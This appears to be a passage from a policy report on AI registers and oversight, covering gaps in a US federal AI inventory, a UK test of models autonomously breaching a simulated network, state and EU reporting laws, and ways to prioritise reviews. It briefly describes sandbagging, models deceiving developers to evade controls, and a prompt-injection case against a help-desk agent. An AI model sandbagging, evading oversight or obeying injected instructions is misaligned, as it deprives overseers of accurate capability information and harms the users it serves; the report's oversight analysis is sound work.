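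Many such tools won't have an individual entry. OMB's list of everyday uses that agencies can report collectively includes drafting documents, generating code and "managing or implementing security controls for information systems". Software that controls an agency's cyber defences may have extensive access to its network, but the public may see little more than a "yes" on a short form unless the agency decides that the use is high-impact.

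Adding all four questions to every entry would be a poor solution. The 102 entries for versions of Copilot would repeat much of the same information about models, and few of the offices that wrote them could test a model for dangerous capabilities. The developer is much better able to do that, and only has to do it once per model. Permissions and the need for approval, however, vary from office to office, and often only the agency knows them.

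### What the UK found in December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recently published a good example of measuring a dangerous capability. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break in by themselves. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong security controls and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

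Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

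The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. So an official who uses GPT-6.2 Astra to draft letters doesn't necessarily have a hacking tool. But the model has the capability, and the safeguards keep users from accessing it. The inventory has no field for whether an agency's version has those safeguards.

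Suppose an agency listed an OpenAI coding assistant when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the vendor later switched it to GPT-6.2 Astra. The purpose, vendor and start date would stay the same, so the entry could remain accurate without being updated, and a reviewer comparing the inventories from before and after the switch would not see that the model had changed.

Capabilities also change faster than an annual list is updated. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had completed AISI's hardest simulated attack. Agencies had to publish their 2025 inventories by late January, before either result. After that, OMB required updates only to show that high-impact uses had met the April deadline for safeguards, and encouraged other updates.

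### Uses and models that no agency lists

The exemptions described earlier cover much of the government work where dangerous capabilities are most likely to matter. A US agency that uses AI to break into foreign networks is probably part of the Defense Department or the intelligence community, which are both exempt. Secrecy is reasonable for this work, and overseers with clearance may well see lists that the public doesn't, as GAO's auditors did. Civilian agencies can also leave out most basic and applied research, which could include early work on a biological model that nobody yet plans to use.

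A larger gap than secrecy is that the inventory lists only what agencies use, so a model that only its developer uses can't appear in it, however capable it is. GPT-6.2 Astra already had the capability when AISI tested it in mid-November, before OpenAI launched it. A developer might use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time the developer's staff could misuse the model, someone could steal it, or it could act in ways the developer didn't intend.

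Extending the agencies' lists would not fix this. The information has to come from the developers, and the EU, California and New York have all passed laws requiring them to provide it.

### Who has to report in the EU, California and New York

The three laws cover similar companies but require different things from them. The numbers of developers and models in the table are rough guesses, since there seems to be no published official count for any of the three laws.

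| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of "frontier" models | Developers of "frontier" models |
| Main trigger | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
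| Extra duties | – | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Likely coverage | Perhaps a few dozen models | Perhaps five to ten large developers | Perhaps five to ten large developers |
| Who reads the reports | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

Each law uses the computing power that went into training as a stand-in for capability. This measure is crude, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

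#### The EU's notification duty

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the condition for systemic risk or when it becomes clear that it will, so the notification can arrive before training has finished. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes official guidance on how the classification relates to computing power. The Commission can change the computing threshold and designate a model that the provider hasn't notified. OMB doesn't clearly have such power over the high-impact label.

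A notification must show that the model meets the condition. For most models the evidence will presumably be a figure for computing power, from which the Commission can tell that a model is large but not whether it can attack a network. More useful information should come from the provider's other duties, which, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), include evaluating the model, testing it against deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. The article names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies whose general-purpose models fall under the act, though not all of their models necessarily pose systemic risk.

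The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, but it had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best way to learn about a model that the developer has not reported.

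The EU's rules are weaker on internal use. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider may have to notify the Commission early about a model it plans to sell, but a company that keeps a very capable model for its own research may not have to notify the Commission at all.

#### California's confidential reports

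SB 53 does require a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The state could learn about a dangerous model from these summaries before any customer, journalist or other agency knows it exists.

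Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples of companies covered. Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold have fewer duties but must also report "critical safety incidents". According to Mayer Brown (2025), they have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

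The public sees very little of this because the California Legislature exempted both the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. The office can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. It must also write an annual report for the legislature.

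Confidentiality makes sense for a document that might describe how a model could help an attacker. But outsiders have done much of the useful work on the federal inventory, such as identifying Mobile Fortify's vendor and questioning doubtful labels, and they can't do the same with confidential filings in California. The state is relying on the emergency management agency that receives the filings to understand them.

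Large developers must publish some information themselves. National Law Review describes the "frontier AI framework", a public document that explains how a company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models and governs their internal use. Large developers must also publish a report when they release a new model.

#### New York's list of developers

New York's law comes closest to creating a register, but it would list companies rather than AI systems. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed one.

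New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't require a list of the company's models, although the new office can ask for more information. The public list will probably add little to what readers already know, such as that OpenAI and Google develop advanced AI. It will be more useful to officials, who will know whom to call in an emergency.

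The confidential reports should tell the office more. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts. If ten companies qualify, they would send about 40 summaries a year. A small team could read all of them carefully, so dilution is hardly a concern.

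Under the New York State Senate's text, the office "shall review" incident reports from developers, a guarantee that ordinary entries in the federal inventory don't have. But the law doesn't explicitly require anyone to review the internal-use summaries, which are more likely to reveal a dangerous capability before it causes harm. Developers will pay the office's running costs, which should at least make it easier to hire people who can understand the summaries.

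### Would the developers' reports have revealed the Astra models?

AISI's result would probably not count as a critical safety incident in New York, because the model broke into a simulated network on request, without causing actual harm or deceiving its developer. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

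However, the capability would be hard to leave out of a risk assessment. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California uses the same definition and requires identical frameworks and release reports. When releasing a model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of these risks, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

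Constantin reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model. California's law was already in force, but OpenAI might have published the rating without it. Either way, the public learned about the capability from the developer and then from AISI's test, not from the federal inventory.

Under both state laws, a company's framework describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. So companies are again classifying their own models, and they have an interest in finding that a profitable one falls below the threshold. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But reasonable good-faith mistakes are exempt, and the law doesn't make the state responsible for running its own tests.

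AISI's test is valuable because it gave an outside check on OpenAI's rating, much as OIRA checked agencies' labels on their draft rules. Its result matched OpenAI's rating, but one match covering two models from a single company is little evidence of whether other developers rate their models honestly. AISI says it expects to test models from other developers.

### The federal testing framework

The US government has set up its own way to identify models with dangerous cyber capabilities, but developers don't have to take part. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which told the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model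 Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' early access to such models.

Unlike the inventory, this process sorts models by what they can do, and it measures capability directly, which the EU and state thresholds don't. But this part of the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might not qualify. The order also expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models (Mayer Brown, 2026), so a developer with something to hide could decline to take part.

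The government finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 10 September. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see why the public can't know which companies have agreed to take part.

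Congress had not required any of this by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes one bill that would require developers of advanced AI to be more open about their models, report incidents and accept outside audits. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The inventory does not link its entries to this process. Even if the Treasury has designated GPT-6.2 Astra as a covered model, an agency that uses it to write code has no field for recording the designation, and its chief AI officer may not know about it.

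## How could reviewers put the most dangerous systems first?

Reviewers could ask a few factual questions about every system, group the systems by underlying model, and give each model a quick screening. They could then test the few models that look dangerous and save full review for uses that give a capable model wide access. AI companies already do some of this, and researchers have proposed that regulators do most of the rest, but the federal inventory does none of it.

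This procedure would add to the high-impact label, not replace it.

### The steps

1. **Ask every owner the same questions.** These would cover what the federal form leaves out about a system's model, permissions and need for human approval, and whether the developer's usual safeguards are switched on. Officials can answer them by looking things up, much as chemical plants reported the quantities they held, without having to interpret "principal basis".
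2. **Group the entries by model.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. An overseer could do the same with the 102 Copilot entries and ask Microsoft about the models once.
3. **Screen the models.** Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend the computing power used in training as an "initial filter". It would decide which models deserve a closer look, but generally not which safeguards they need.
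4. **Test the models that the screen picks out.** OpenAI starts with cheap automated tests and brings in experts when the results are unclear.
5. **Fully review the riskiest uses of those models.** The reviewer now looks at one agency's system, including its permissions and safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 3,611 federal entries run on 300 models and the screen picks out 20 of them. Testers then examine 20 models instead of 3,611 uses. If 600 entries run on those 20 models and 50 of those entries have wide permissions, fully reviewing the 50 takes 2,000 hours at the 40 hours each assumed earlier.

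The steps can't replace one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point about three kinds of threshold, based on computing power, capability and risk. Computing power is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of risk, so it should be used first, when a mistake leads only to an unnecessary test.

### Which screen works best

| Screen | Cost | What it misses | How to game it |
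|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing power | Low, and available before training ends | Small models with strong reasoning, and specialised models | Build on an existing model, or misreport the figure |
| Developer's spending | Very low, since few companies qualify | Dangerous models from smaller developers | Split the spending among subsidiaries |
| Benchmark results | Moderate | Models that are dangerous in one field but poor at general tests | Make the model underperform |
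| Access to tools and sensitive systems | Low per entry, but every owner must answer | Models that do harm through advice alone | Describe the permissions vaguely |

#### Training computing power

Heim and Koessler think computing power is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a weaker model.

That argument has weakened since they made it. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say it almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill of the time. Such models also do better when given more computing power to work on a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that.

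*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold rules it examined attaches any duty to computing power used after training. It cites four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold:

- fine-tune a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reuse parts of existing models
- expand an existing model
- give the model much more computing power when it runs

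Heim and Koessler say another advantage is that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could verify the figure. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in the three jurisdictions it covers still rely on what developers report and have no independent technical way to check it.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing power gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in April 2025. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, they expected the number to rise from two to between 45 and 148. They extrapolated from models released between 2017 and 2023, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but an office staffed for 30 models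 will probably be too small.

A regulator could instead cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit an office with a fixed number of staff, but a model doesn't become less dangerous when larger ones appear. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen today will still be able to in 2028, when it may be far behind the largest models.

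It isn't obvious which way a fixed threshold should move. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. There is reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if many small companies start to cross it.

#### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general AI.

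They also make a version of the dilution argument, warning that an outdated computing threshold "could divert regulators' attention and resources" from the most worrying risks, especially as governments have so few technical experts. Dilution is much more plausible here than in the federal inventory, because someone may have to understand test results, risk assessments and incident reports for each model above a legal threshold, whereas the inventory entry for an email sorter is one short form.

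Reviewing the whole company can also reveal dangers that no single model poses. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Either might be fairly safe alone, but together they could be dangerous.

A company could try to escape scrutiny by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and an attempt would be fairly obvious with so few companies near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to a bigger problem, which is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend far less.

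A developer's size is a good basis for deciding whom to ask for information for an AI register, but a poor one for choosing which entries to review. Government offices buy a lot of their everyday AI from very large companies, so choosing entries by developer size would select many harmless chatbots along with the dangerous systems.

#### Benchmark results

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, while computing power and spending are only indirect signs of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Under that definition, o1-mini's size wouldn't have affected whether it counted as frontier AI.

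The definition leaves out a model trained on biological data if it does badly at everything outside biology. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers. They also note that if general progress slowed, very few systems might meet the definition. The systems that no longer met it would be just as capable as before.

#### Access

Registers are best placed to screen systems by access, because the agency decides what its system can reach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that computing thresholds and companies' safety frameworks cover what developers must do as capability rises, but barely address who else may obtain the capability.

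Anthropic includes access in one of its own thresholds, which covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has both "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and later perhaps in government.

An agency could understate its system's permissions on the form, but its security staff can check the answer against the system's actual accounts without knowing much about AI. However, checking access would not reveal the danger of a chatbot that has no tools but gives a user good advice on making a weapon.

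The best screen probably combines several criteria. A model would go on to testing if it exceeded a computing threshold or scored near the top on general or specialised benchmarks. Reviewers would also look more closely at any system with administrator rights or access to very sensitive data, whatever model it used. This combination would produce more false alarms than any one screen. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would keep most false alarms from leading to full reviews.

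### Testing the models that pass the screen

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how testing in stages can work. Every model the framework covers first goes through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance. A group of company leaders can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a "Deep Dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

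OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses a request and gives it the best tools available. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* started with a preliminary assessment, followed by a comprehensive one and then a decision about capability.

OpenAI's Astra went through a similar process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Moving from a strong suspicion to a decision took 25 days, which is quick for a full review but would be far too long to spend on every entry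 on a register.

A register should record test results as well as the company's rating, because companies change the rules behind their ratings. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework it uses to rate its models. If the new version defines "Critical" differently, two models with the same rating may not be equally dangerous.

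According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. OpenAI's tests can therefore still include models that the law doesn't cover.

#### Can a model hide what it can do?

A model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic concedes that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume the model is as capable as it could plausibly be.

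Sandbagging casts doubt only on poor test results. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can, whatever it knew about the test, but one that fails may have lacked the skill or the right tools, or may not have tried. OpenAI similarly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. Reviewers should therefore readily move a system up the queue after a strong result, but be much slower to move it down after a weak one.

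Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating only models with dangerous properties would give companies a reason not to investigate or disclose those properties. Requiring every model flagged by the initial screen to take the tests would help, preferably with someone outside the company running them.

#### Too few testers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The field may have grown since, but these groups already have to choose which systems to test, based partly on a system's expected risk and partly on how much they expect to learn from testing it.

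The strongest reason to group entries by model is that a few hundred people could test 20 models a year and share the results with every agency, but they couldn't examine 3,611 uses nearly as closely. Agencies' own security staff can check permissions in the meantime.

### What workplace inspections suggest about statistical targeting

Computers could help choose which systems to review, and there is good evidence for this from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied whether OSHA could have made better choices about which workplaces to inspect.

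To choose which workplaces to inspect, the agency asked 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries each year, according to an online appendix by Johnson and colleagues. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary one. When a local office couldn't inspect everything on its list, software randomly picked which workplaces to visit. The researchers could therefore compare similar workplaces that differed mainly in whether the software had picked them.

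On average, an OSHA inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries and which would improve most after an inspection. They estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces likely to improve most, and nearly that many by inspecting those predicted to have the most injuries. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million to society over the decade they studied.

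In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same researchers estimate that the new methods, which OSHA didn't use, would have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers with no increase in the inspection budget. The estimated benefits don't seem to depend on hindsight, because they were similar when the researchers trained their models only on lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to lists from 2007 to 2010.

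An AI overseer couldn't copy this yet, because OSHA had data from thousands of inspections and a count of injuries at each workplace, while the federal inventory has no such record of harm. For uses that affect individuals, agencies could start one by counting complaints, false matches and successful appeals. A statistical model might then predict which kinds of tool go wrong. It couldn't predict much about catastrophic harm, which is so rare that there are hardly any cases, so reviewers would still need capability tests and their own judgement.

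Reviewers can apply some of the study's lessons without better data. OSHA relied on past injury rates, but a workplace with a bad record may no longer be the most dangerous. Likewise, a reviewer shouldn't rely too heavily on last year's AI entries. The study also found that predicting injuries worked almost as well as predicting how much an inspection would reduce them, so a reviewer who can judge which systems are most dangerous may not need to work out exactly how much good each review would do.

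### Random checks of the low-risk group

Any screen will miss some dangerous systems, and reviewers won't find them if they look only at the systems it selects. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) describes this problem at OSHA. The agency chose which firms to inspect by injury rates alone, so it visited many that were following the rules and missed dangerous ones that had reported inaccurately or whose hazards hadn't yet caused serious harm.

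OSHA audited a random sample of workplaces to check their reports and fined those whose answers were wrong. It also put some workplaces on its inspection list because they had reported very few injuries or hadn't replied. The audits found little misreporting, but they couldn't reveal a hazard that hadn't injured anyone yet. AI registers have the same difficulty with a dangerous capability that nobody has misused.

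An AI overseer could take a random sample of the entries labelled low-risk and check each one properly. If a share p of them is mislabelled, the probability that a sample of n entries contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3% mislabelled and a sample of 100, that is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Rarer mistakes need much larger samples:

| Share mislabelled | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
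|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 78% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every mislabelled entry. If 3% of entries were mislabelled, a reviewer who missed 30% of them, as the radiologists did with cancers in the clinic, would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100.

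If 3% of the 3,166 entries without the high-impact label in the federal inventory were mislabelled, that would be 95 entries. A sample of 100 would find about three of them and miss the other 92. The check therefore mainly tests whether the labels are reliable, and corrects few of them. If all three came from one department or rested on the same reading of "principal basis", the reviewer would know where to look next. If the sample contained none, the rate would probably be below 3%, but dozens of mislabelled entries could remain.

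At four hours per entry, the sample would take 400 hours, as long as ten full reviews. That is worthwhile for an overseer that would otherwise have to trust 3,166 labels. The overseer should separately check all 110 entries that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then downgraded, because mistakes are probably more common there.

Random checks are a poor way to find a single catastrophic system. If one such system were among the 3,166 entries, a sample of 100 would have about a 3% chance of including it. Asking which model each system uses and what it can access would be far more likely to reveal it, if its owner answered truthfully.

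### When should reviewers look again?

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors write down the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. In a register, these changes would be good reasons for a new look:

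| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The vendor switches to a more capable model | The model's test results, then its uses with wide access |
| The system gains new accounts, tools or data | That use's permissions and safeguards |
| Staff stop approving its actions | What it can now do alone, and who can stop it |
| The agency gets a version with fewer safeguards | Who can use it, and for what |
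| The system starts to affect different people or decisions | The high-impact label |
| Somebody reports a serious incident | Every use of the same model |

Companies' frameworks have similar triggers. OpenAI's covers new frontier models, agents substantially more capable than before, and big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. If a model is below OpenAI's "High" threshold, smaller models derived from it ordinarily need no extra safeguards unless there is reason to think their capability has increased significantly. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It allows itself 30 days to publish the analysis for certain models that it uses only internally.

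Too many triggers would cause the dilution the procedure is supposed to prevent. Suppose a vendor updated the model behind all 102 Copilot entries every month, and each update triggered a full review of every entry. That would be 1,224 reviews a year, taking nearly 49,000 hours, more than twice what the ten-person office in the earlier example has. If the entries were grouped, the office would make 12 quick checks of the model a year and look at particular uses only if the model had become much more capable.

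Vendors don't always announce such changes. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool called stampr-AI, which looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of the model behind an online service. An overseer could use a similar tool to detect a switch without waiting for the agency to report it.

### Five invented entries

Suppose an agency's register has five entries. Reviewers give each entry two scores out of ten, one for its possible effect on individuals and one for its capability and access.

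| Entry | Underlying model | What it does | Effect on individuals | Capability and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Frontier model | Finds flights, and an employee approves each booking | 1 | 3 |
| CV scorer | Simple statistical model | Ranks job applicants | 8 | 1 |
| Face-matching app | Specialised image model | Compares a face with government records during a police stop | 9 | 2 |
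| Help-desk agent | Mid-range general model | Resets passwords and installs software with administrator rights | 5 | 6 |
| Security-testing agent | Frontier model with its cyber safeguards off | Attacks the agency's own network overnight to find weaknesses | 1 | 9 |

If reviewers rank the systems by their effect on individuals, the face-matching app comes first because a false match could get somebody arrested. The CV scorer is second, and the help-desk agent is third because it could lock employees out or expose their files. The travel assistant and the security-testing agent tie for last.

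Reviewers who rank these systems by capability and access would put the security-testing agent first and the help-desk agent second. The help-desk agent's model is weaker, but somebody could hide instructions in a support request and trick the agent into handing over an account. The travel assistant comes third because it can do very little without approval, even though it may run on the same model as the security-testing agent. The face-matching app and the CV scorer come last because each does only one thing.

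Now suppose there is time for two full reviews. The face-matching app and the security-testing agent are the obvious choices, but a reviewer who adds the two scores together won't choose both:

| How the scores are added | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | Face-matching app (11) | Help-desk agent (11) |
| Effect on individuals counts double | Face-matching app (20) | CV scorer (17) |
| Capability and access count double | Security-testing agent (19) | Help-desk agent (17) |

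With equal weights, the security-testing agent scores 10, one point short of a review. Adding the scores favours systems that are moderately worrying in both ways over those that are extremely worrying in one. It also requires somebody to decide how many wrongful arrests are as bad as a network attack, a judgement that is then hidden in the formula's weights.

A supporter of a single score could rank each system by the higher of its two scores, which would pick the right two systems here. That is a big improvement, but the supporter would still be assuming that a nine for effect on individuals is as serious as a nine for capability and access.

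Two queues avoid the comparison and also suit reviewers' different expertise. A statistician and a civil rights lawyer could examine the face-matching app's error rates and appeal process, while a security specialist would be more useful for the two agents. If the queues mostly need different experts, a backlog in one delays the other less.

The overseer still has to divide its review hours between the two queues. The federal inventory already has 445 high-impact entries, while the capability queue might have 50, so an overseer that worked through the larger queue first might never reach the smaller one. It could reserve some hours for each queue and let either one use hours the other doesn't need. The help-desk agent would be next in the capability queue, so the security specialist would review it right after finishing the first system.
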